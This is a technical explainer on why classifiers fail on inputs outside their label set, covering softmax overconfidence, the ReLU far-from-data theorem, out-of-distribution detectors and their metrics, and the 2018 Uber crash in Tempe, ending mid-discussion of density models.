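# Inputs with no label in the training distribution: why classifiers fail on novel events and whether such events can be generated automatically

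## What does it mean for an input to have no label?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. Its designers give it a fixed list of possible answers, called the label set, and fit it to examples that people have already sorted. Spam filters, programs that assign medical billing codes and the vision software of driverless cars all work this way. An input has no label when no answer on the classifier's list is right for it, and any of these programs can receive such an input.

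A short video from Japan, posted on Reddit, shows a driver meeting a tsunami coming up the road, turning his car around and escaping just ahead of the water. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, discussed what a driverless car would have done in *How would a robocar handle an oncoming tsunami?*, a blog post that the robotics site Robohub republished in April 2016. He was fairly optimistic, mainly because he expected engineers to put such events into their simulators.

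### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A small vision classifier might have four labels: car, pedestrian, cyclist and clear road. Its engineers train it on photographs that people have marked with one of these labels. The photographs were taken in certain cities, with certain cameras, and in certain weather and hours of the day. The process that produced them is the training distribution.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a neural-network classifier as two pieces joined together. The larger piece turns the image into a list of numbers, the features, which training has shaped to help tell the labels apart. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per label. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

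$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 2 for car, 1 for pedestrian, 0 for cyclist and −1 for clear road. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which total about 11.5. Dividing each by the total gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. People read these as probabilities, and the classifier's answer is "car".

Softmax divides all the probability among the four labels, so the four numbers add up to one whatever the photograph shows. It reserves no probability for the possibility that none of the labels fits. A photograph of the wave therefore also gets four positive numbers, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest.

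*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) formally defines the condition as the true label $y$ lying outside $\mathbb{Y}_{in}$, the set of labels used in training. Under this definition, the input still has a true label. For example, a human labeller could look at a picture and write "tsunami", even though that word is not among the training labels.

Whether an input has a label depends on the list of labels as much as on the event. If the list were only "free space" and "obstacle", the correct label for the wave would be "obstacle". A coarser list leaves fewer inputs without a label, but it gives the rest of the car less information. Adding an "other" label gives every input a correct label in principle, but engineers have to choose examples of "other" to train on, and a wall of water may look nothing like them.

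### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Most machine learning relies on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) notes that the field has no agreed precise definition of the term and that researchers often leave theirs implicit. This causes confusion because some OOD inputs have a valid label and others have none.

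In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $x$ changes while the relation between $x$ and the label $y$ stays the same. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose engineers trained its vision on daytime images and then flew it at night. A pedestrian looks different in the dark, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". A semantic shift introduces inputs that belong to none of the trained categories. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs and now has to label an aeroplane, with "no hope of reaching a correct label".

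Semantic and covariate shifts can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. For a system with no category for bicycles, a bicycle is a semantic shift, nightfall is a covariate shift for the categories it does have, and a bicycle at night is both. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) makes the same distinction for driving, classing an unfamiliar animal in front of the car as a semantic shift and fog, rain or an unfamiliar town as covariate shifts. The tsunami is mainly a semantic shift, though the picture is also unlike anything in ordinary road footage.

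Designers usually want a classifier to give the existing label when only the light has changed, but to withhold an answer when the object belongs to no known category. In the second case, a car should also warn someone or hand over control. Yang and colleagues allow that in high-risk work, such as reading medical images, designers may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training data, even where an existing label would fit.

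Yang and colleagues use "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, but Sinha and colleagues use it for a change in how often the known labels occur, as when engineers move a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. This second kind of shift does not create inputs without a label.

### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The simplest case is a category missing from the label set, like the aeroplane shown to the cat-and-dog model. More photographs of cats and dogs will not make "cat" or "dog" the right answer. Somebody has to add the missing label, which requires knowing what it is.

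A category can also be on the list but have no training examples. Hospitals record diagnoses with a coding system called ICD-10, which has about 155,000 codes. In *Mimic-IV-ICD*, Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) built a test for automatic coding from 122,317 hospital admissions, and only 26,096 of the codes occur in those records. The training portion contains 25,230 of these, and the other 866 occur only in the records held back for tuning and testing. A program trained on this data has no examples of those 866 codes, yet each is a correct answer for at least one record and has a written description. The American version of ICD-10 also has an entry for tsunamis, under the heading *Tidal wave due to earthquake or volcanic eruption*.

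The description makes a practical difference. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, separate classes that have no examples but do have some side-information, such as a description or a set of attributes, from classes about which the training process supplied nothing whatever. With side-information a program can try to link the new class to familiar ones, a technique called zero-shot learning. Without it there is nothing to link. (Geng and colleagues name their kinds of class after Donald Rumsfeld's "known knowns". So does *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), with different meanings: a "known unknown" is a labelled counter-example in the older scheme and, in the newer one, a gap in knowledge of which the model is aware. The phrases are best left alone.)

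In the third situation, people disagree about the right response or do not know it. Handa City in Japan advises residents that in principle they should not flee a tsunami by car, because cars cause traffic jams and hinder the evacuation. *Risk of Being Caught by Tsunami and Traffic Accident Risk* (Takei and Okumura, 2018) reports that after the 2011 earthquake Japan began to allow evacuation by car where a community really needs it. The paper sets out to model the dangers: queues that leave people in the path of the water, and collisions with pedestrians. A labeller could not determine the right response from one frame of the Reddit video, because it depends on how near the high ground is, how many other people are driving, and how much weight to give each person's risk. The case therefore falls outside the definition in *Domain Feature Collapse*, which covers only labels that someone can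 produce from the input alone. Adding labels to the list or gathering more footage does not help here.

### Rare scenes and hostile ones

Being rare is different from having no label. To build *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the driverless-car company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult and unusual scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected some 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. The remaining scenes include construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals and furniture on the road. Many show familiar things in unusual arrangements.

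*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that are tilted or half hidden, and others that a car should disregard because they are on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. "Stop sign" is one of the labels, and the training data contain many examples, but a model can still fail on these scenes. Sinha and colleagues point out that this can happen without any distribution shift, simply because a finite training set contained too few such scenes. More data can fix this, at least in principle. Waymo could find its examples of rare scenes because its cars had already driven past them, but searching the logs can't find an event that no car has met.

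Adversarial examples differ because they keep the label of a known object. An attacker adds a change $\delta$, whose size is kept below a small bound, to an image $x$ of the object so that the classifier gets $x + \delta$ wrong. The object and its correct label stay the same, so Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift. Hendrycks and colleagues treat attacks and freak events as separate problems, though they think building systems to withstand worst-case attacks might also help with freak events.

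### Recognising an event and choosing an action

A car has to respond to an object on the road as well as name it. In traditional driving software, a perception module finds and names objects, a prediction module estimates how they will move, and a planning module picks a path. A label set in the ordinary sense belongs to the perception module. Xu and colleagues describe a recent move towards end-to-end systems, which go directly from sensor data to driving actions.

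An end-to-end driving system doesn't need a list of object names. It outputs a path, which could be to turn around, but no training example pairs a scene like the tsunami with that path. Several different paths can also be acceptable in the same scene. For example, a car may reasonably drive partly off the road to avoid an emergency. In building their dataset, Xu and colleagues had expert raters score three possible five-second paths at critical moments from 0 to 10, and required at least one to score above 6.

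Whether a car labels an input correctly does not determine whether it acts correctly. It might mistake the wave for an oncoming lorry and back away, which would be the right action. It might also correctly identify deep water and stop, as cautious software tends to do, which would leave it in the path of the tsunami. Sinha and colleagues argue that roboticists should therefore judge OOD inputs by their effect on the decisions of the whole machine, since an error in one component may or may not change them.

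### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if its score passes a threshold. A common baseline score is one minus the largest softmax probability. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, that score is 0.36.

Researchers often test a detector by leaving some categories out of the training data, so that they know which inputs should be unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues describe a standard test with handwritten digits, in which researchers train on six of the ten digits, then test on all ten and see whether the detector flags the other four. Those four digits are new only to the classifier. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* acknowledges that this kind of set-up only partly covers the hardest case, because there may be infinitely many possible classes and nobody can list them all.

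Two metrics, AUROC and FPR95, summarise the results. AUROC (the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false ones) is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

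Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar road photographs and five unfamiliar ones. Sixteen of the familiar photographs score 0.2 or less, three score 0.5, and one, perhaps with glare on the lens, scores 0.9. Accepting 95% of the familiar photographs means accepting 19, so the threshold is just above 0.5.

| Unfamiliar photograph | Score | Familiar photographs with a lower score | Result at the threshold |
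|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 20 | flagged |
| B | 0.80 | 19 | flagged |
| C | 0.70 | 19 | flagged |
| D | 0.40 | 16 | accepted |
| E | 0.30 | 16 | accepted |

The detector correctly ranks 90 of the 100 possible pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar photograph, so its AUROC is 0.90. It accepts two of the five unfamiliar photographs, so its FPR95 is 40%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss a large share of unfamiliar inputs.

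Papers differ in how they compute FPR95. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the definition just given. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) instead sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then reports the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. With only five unfamiliar photographs, the detector must catch all five. The threshold drops to just under 0.3 and the detector flags four of the 20 familiar photographs, so FPR95 becomes 20%, while the AUROC remains 0.90.

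Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) notes that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. On the road, familiar scenes far outnumber unfamiliar ones. Suppose unfamiliar scenes were as common as Waymo's rare ones, three in every 10,000. In 10,000 scenes, the detector in the example, with its threshold just above 0.5, would catch about two of the three unfamiliar ones and raise about 500 false alarms.

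## Why does a classifier answer confidently when every answer is wrong?

A detector that flags low-confidence answers is useful only if the classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. Often the classifier is nearly as confident about unfamiliar inputs, partly because of softmax and partly because of the network that produces the logits.

### Softmax compares the labels only with each other

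Take a classifier with two labels, car and pedestrian. One photograph gets logits of 10 and 8, and another gets −8 and −10. Roughly speaking, a high logit means that the network found a lot in the photograph that goes with the label, and a low one means that it found little. The second photograph therefore shows little evidence of either a car or a pedestrian. Softmax nevertheless gives "car" a probability of 0.88 both times, because with two labels the formula simplifies to

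$$p_{\text{car}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{car}}}}{e^{z_{\text{car}}} + e^{z_{\text{ped}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{car}} - z_{\text{ped}})}}$$

Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 2 in both cases. With any number of labels, adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. At best, then, 0.88 is the probability of a car given that the photograph shows either a car or a pedestrian. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped to tell whether the photograph shows either one.

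Softmax also exaggerates small differences between the labels' scores. With two labels, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* attributes many of classifiers' confident errors to this effect, and notes that softmax rarely spreads probability evenly over the labels when the input is unfamiliar.

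In that paper from 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported an early and often-repeated measurement. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random Gaussian noise, which looks like television static. The network gave an average probability of 91% to the digit it picked, where an even split would have given each digit 10%. On images of printed characters, the average was 92%. A second network, trained on photographs in 100 categories, averaged 77% on noise.

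The 91% confidence was badly wrong as a probability, but the scores were still of some use for comparing inputs. They tended to be lower for noise than for digits that the network recognised correctly, and ranking inputs by confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

Researchers had already tried the obvious response of rejecting any answer below some level of confidence. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that this helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", unrecognisable pictures that a network labels with confidence.

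### Confidence can grow with distance from the training data

Suppose a classifier receives a single number $x$ and gives label A the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose also that all its training examples lay between −3 and 3. Its confidence in A is 0.88 at $x = 2$ and 0.95 at $x = 3$, the edge of the training data. At $x = 10$, far outside that range, it is 0.99995. In training, the classifier learned that a larger $x$ makes A more likely, and its formula continues that trend beyond the training data.

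Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves the same way. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function inside a network that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs computes a piecewise linear function, which means that it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

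The proof starts with any input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that the segment between any two points of a region stays inside it. A line that has left a region therefore can't come back. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From then on the logit of label $k$ is

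$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the slopes $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to that region. The gap between labels $k$ and $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

The score of the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds every other label's score by a margin that grows at a steady rate, so softmax gives that label a probability that approaches 1.

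A slightly more complicated one-dimensional network shows how the regions affect confidence. Let B's logit be 0 and A's be $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-3)$. Between 0 and 3 A's logit rises with $x$, as before, and past 3 it falls. At $x = 3$ the network gives A a probability of 0.95. At $x = 6$ the two logits are equal, so each label gets 0.5. This could be mistaken for doubt about a distant input, but at $x = 16$ the network gives B 0.99995. For negative $x$ both logits are 0, so the probability stays at 0.5 however far the input is from 0.

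The theorem has to exclude regions like this last one. It assumes that no two labels have identical slopes in any region, and it holds for "almost any" starting input, the exceptions being those where two labels tie exactly. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they knew of no way to impose them during training. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant after training, doesn't help either, because it only means that the input has to go further out before the confidence becomes extreme.

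*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of this result, which is a theorem about ReLU networks. It does not strictly cover even Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network, which used a smooth relative of ReLU. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that it also does not cover networks with layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network, because their logits cannot grow without limit. Such networks can still be very confident, since a gap between logits that never exceeds 10 allows a confidence of 0.99995.

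Softmax alone does not make a classifier confident on inputs that belong to none of its classes. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all of these examples, the bumps shrink towards zero and the logits become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities then approach an even split across the classes.

### What changes for images

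Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because brightness has a maximum and an image therefore cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To test how much this matters, they scaled up random noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident about each one. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then brought the scaled inputs back into the valid brightness range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the dataset.

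Ordinary noise gave less extreme results. Their digit classifier's average confidence was only 46%, about half of Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure, but they used a different network and blurrier noise. The theorem does not predict how confident a classifier will be about any particular valid image, such as a photograph of a tsunami.

Other inputs, such as elapsed time, have no such bounds. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to models that forecast a patient's condition from a brain scan and the time elapsed. In the paper's experiments, the limiting behaviour already appeared a few years beyond the observations given to the model.

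### What the proposed remedies guarantee

One remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about inputs far from its data. Hein and colleagues filled half of every training batch with noise images and penalised confident answers on them. In a stronger version, they altered each noise image, within a small range, to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that worst case. They reported the following average confidences for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

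| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other categories) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

With ten labels, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence, so the training achieved its goal on noise without reducing accuracy. It also lowered confidence on house numbers. But confidence did not change on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of objects outside the ten labels. This row is the closest to the case of a new object on the road, and it suggests that a classifier can learn to give low confidence on noise while remaining just as confident about unlisted objects.

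The method gives no guarantee far from the training data. After the stronger training, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change to the network's architecture could remove the problem.

Rashid and colleagues made such a change. They added an extra class for unfamiliar inputs and designed its logit to outgrow the others:

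$$z_{\text{extra}}(x) = w \cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

Here $G(x)$ is the list of features that the network computes, the formula squares each feature separately, and every weight in $w$ must be positive. The ordinary logits are linear in the features, so if the features grow without limit, their squares grow faster than those logits and the extra class eventually has the highest score.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose label A has the logit $x$, label B has the logit 0 and the extra class has the logit $0.1x^2 - 5$. At $x = 2$ the extra class has almost no effect, and A still gets a probability of 0.88. At $x = 10$ A gets 0.99. The extra class overtakes A at about $x = 13.7$, and by $x = 20$ it has nearly all the probability.

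Rashid and colleagues prove that, with this design, the confidence in an ordinary label cannot approach 1 as an input moves outwards. They also prove that, for ReLU networks under a condition like the one in the original theorem, the extra class eventually becomes the top answer in almost every direction. Neither theorem specifies how far out that happens, and $x = 10$ was not far enough in the example above.

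Their experiments show the same difference between distant and realistic inputs. On noise scaled up by a factor of 10,000, their method had an FPR95 of 0% for all five datasets, while ordinary classifiers accepted 99% or more of these inputs as familiar. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on an extra set of unfamiliar images, also failed most of these tests. A "none of these" class without the squared features gave erratic results.

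On realistic images the squared features made little difference. For CIFAR-10 the FPR95 was 51.1% with ordinary training, 6.0% with the new method and 5.7% with the plain "none" class. Both extra classes were trained on 300,000 miscellaneous images, which probably explains most of the improvement. The theorems do not guarantee a similar improvement on inputs unlike those images.

### Training rewards only the features that separate the labels

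An ordinary photograph of an object that isn't among the classifier's labels may not be far from the training data. For such a photograph, the features that the network has learned matter more than the geometry of ReLU networks.

Li and colleagues ask why the cat-and-dog classifier from their definition of semantic shift might be confident about an aeroplane. Training reduces the classifier's error on cats and dogs by strengthening the features that tell them apart. A feature that responds to wings would not reduce that error, so training does not favour it. If the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier can be confident even though the aeroplane looks like neither animal.

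Suppose the network has learned to use only two features, pointed shapes and long snouts. The cat logit is five times the score for pointed shapes, and the dog logit is five times the score for long snouts. An aeroplane with sharp tail fins scores 0.8 for pointed shapes and 0.1 for snouts, so the logits are 4 and 0.5 and the probability of "cat" is 0.97. The aeroplane's lack of fur, legs and eyes doesn't affect this result because the network doesn't use those features.

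Real networks learn many more than two features, but the problem persists. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. This makes sense because the network could separate its three classes without learning what distinguishes a cat from another furry animal. Even a network trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classified pictures of striped textures with about the same confidence as familiar photographs.

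The problem is worse when a new category resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of classifiers to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence. A new kind of vehicle may therefore be harder to detect as new than an object unlike any known category.

Detectors still catch some new objects. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, this is mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the detectors register anything new. An object from an unseen class tends to activate fewer of the features that count towards any known label, so all the logits are low, as in the pair (−8, −10). A detector that uses the largest logit can pick this up, but softmax hides how low the logits are.

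If the hypothesis is right, such a detector should make predictable mistakes. It may flag a pedestrian half hidden behind a van as new, because few familiar features are visible. It may also miss a strange object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object supplies all the features needed for a high logit. In a photograph of a wave coming up a street full of parked cars, for example, the cars may produce a high logit for "car", and the detector may miss the wave.

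Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, accept that existing methods work by detecting missing familiar features, but argue that the network holds more information than those methods use. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight before adding up the logits. A small weight almost removes its feature from the total. This does no harm when separating known classes, but the feature might have helped to reveal an unknown one. Their detector uses the features both before and after this multiplication. It outperformed earlier methods, and removing either set of features made it worse. This suggests that the last layer causes some of the failure to detect unknown classes, and that a detector can correct that part. Such a detector still depends on the features that the network happened to learn from the known classes.

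### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its recent positions and a goal that depended on its classification. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

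Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement each time it reclassified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
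| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The correct label, "pedestrian", was on the list, but the software never chose it. The NTSB attributes this to Herzberg crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Even the right label might not have been enough, because pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software had to predict a crossing from observed movement, and could do so only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

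At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, and in such cases it was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually instead of braking as hard as those limits allowed. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

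The classifier was one failure among several. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The published timeline also gives the labels without their probabilities, so the crash is not direct evidence of overconfidence. It does show how much can depend on a label once other software uses it. Even "other", which sounds cautious, led the car's software to treat a moving person as stationary.

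Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the revised version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

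## Can a detector tell that an input is new?

An OOD detector can use softmax confidence, but it can also use the logits (whose overall level softmax discards), the features used to compute the logits, or a second model trained to describe the inputs themselves.

### Four ways to score an input

The baseline score, one minus the largest softmax probability, is high when the classifier hesitates between its labels. The energy score uses the logits directly:

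$$u_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant that the engineer chooses, often 1. Softmax gave the same confidence, 0.88, to a photograph with logits of 10 and 8 and to one with logits of −8 and −10. Their energies are −10.1 and 7.9, so the energy score ranks the second as much less familiar.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest known class:

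$$u_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the list of features for the input, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the features normally vary around those averages. A deviation counts for more in a feature that normally varies little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent feature has a standard deviation of 10. An input that is 3 units from the class average in the first feature scores 9, while one that is 10 units from it in the second scores 1.

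The fourth score uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training inputs without using their labels. The model assigns each input a density $p(x)$, also called its likelihood, and the score is $-\log p(x)$. Inputs unlike the training data should get a low density and therefore a high score.

Li and colleagues argue that none of these is the quantity a detector needs, which is the probability that the input came from a different source. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unfamiliar and these inputs follow a distribution $q$, while familiar inputs follow $p$. Then

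$$P(\text{new} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

The training data contain no information about $q$ or $\pi$. A score can still detect new inputs if it tends to increase with this probability, and the dispute is about how often that happens.

### How much the features reveal

Li and colleagues estimated the best that a feature-based detector could do, using four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories. Two were ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, and two were vision transformers, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. The unfamiliar images came from Textures, the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains categories from a larger version of ImageNet that do not overlap with the thousand.

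For each combination, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on images it had not seen. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no access to the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder collections. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary, but a detector without any unfamiliar examples would have little chance of finding that boundary.

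The Mahalanobis detector did considerably worse than the oracle, and much of the difference came from irrelevant features. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features, and an unfamiliar input is unusual in only one of them, by four standard deviations. That feature adds 16 to the squared distance, where a familiar input would add about 1. But the total for familiar inputs is about 1,000 and typically varies by 45 either way, so a difference of 15 is hard to detect. The detector's AUROC would be about 0.59, whereas a detector that used only the right feature would be almost perfect.

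Li and colleagues measured this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They applied it to the familiar and unfamiliar features combined and kept between 32 and 256 directions, whichever number worked best. Keeping only these directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

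With one of the vision transformers, the 32 directions that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a detector on one kind of new input may therefore make it worse at detecting others.

Sometimes a network has none of the features a detector needs. When Li and colleagues tested the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks on images of dogs, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

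### Doubt about the label

Logit-based scores have a different weakness, because an input can be hard to label without being new. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that have ImageNet labels, such as a keyboard and a mouse on a desk. It is reasonable for a classifier's confidence to be split among those labels, even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify such photographs and found that logit-based detectors separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

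Detectors also make the opposite mistake of treating unfamiliar inputs as familiar. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and the three unfamiliar collections, the baseline softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images (its FPR95). The energy score, the largest logit and the entropy of the probabilities each missed more than 60% on average.

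Li and colleagues also tried adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores, in case each detected inputs that the other missed. This helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two collections.

### Larger models and ensembles

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, some of which may reveal a new object. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet were generally also better at detection. But progress on the hard cases was slow. Even with the features of the largest model they examined, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector did worse than the oracle at every model size.

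Some of the highest scores are more simply explained by earlier training on similar images. Several networks had trained on the larger version of ImageNet, the source of ImageNet-OOD, before their final training on the thousand categories. They had therefore already seen images of the unfamiliar kind, though those categories were missing from the final label set. Their detection scores jumped, while their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed.

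An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Suppose that on one image, two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. On another image, one gives "cat" 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99. The average for each label is 0.5 on both images, but the networks disagree only on the second. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt that comes from limited data, and many expect it to be high for unfamiliar inputs.

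Li and colleagues object that more familiar data should make the networks agree, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They tested this on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation of the uncertainty in its last layer. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single network. This is weaker evidence against full ensembles, because a last layer has few parameters for the data to determine, whereas separately trained networks may learn different features and keep disagreeing about unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues also criticise outlier exposure and an added "unseen" class because both depend on the examples chosen for training.

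### Why density models do not settle the matter

A generative model doesn't need labels, because it learns what the inputs look like rather than how to tell them apart. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) tested three kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. All three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

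They reported the results for one model, Glow, in bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing. A model trained on house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

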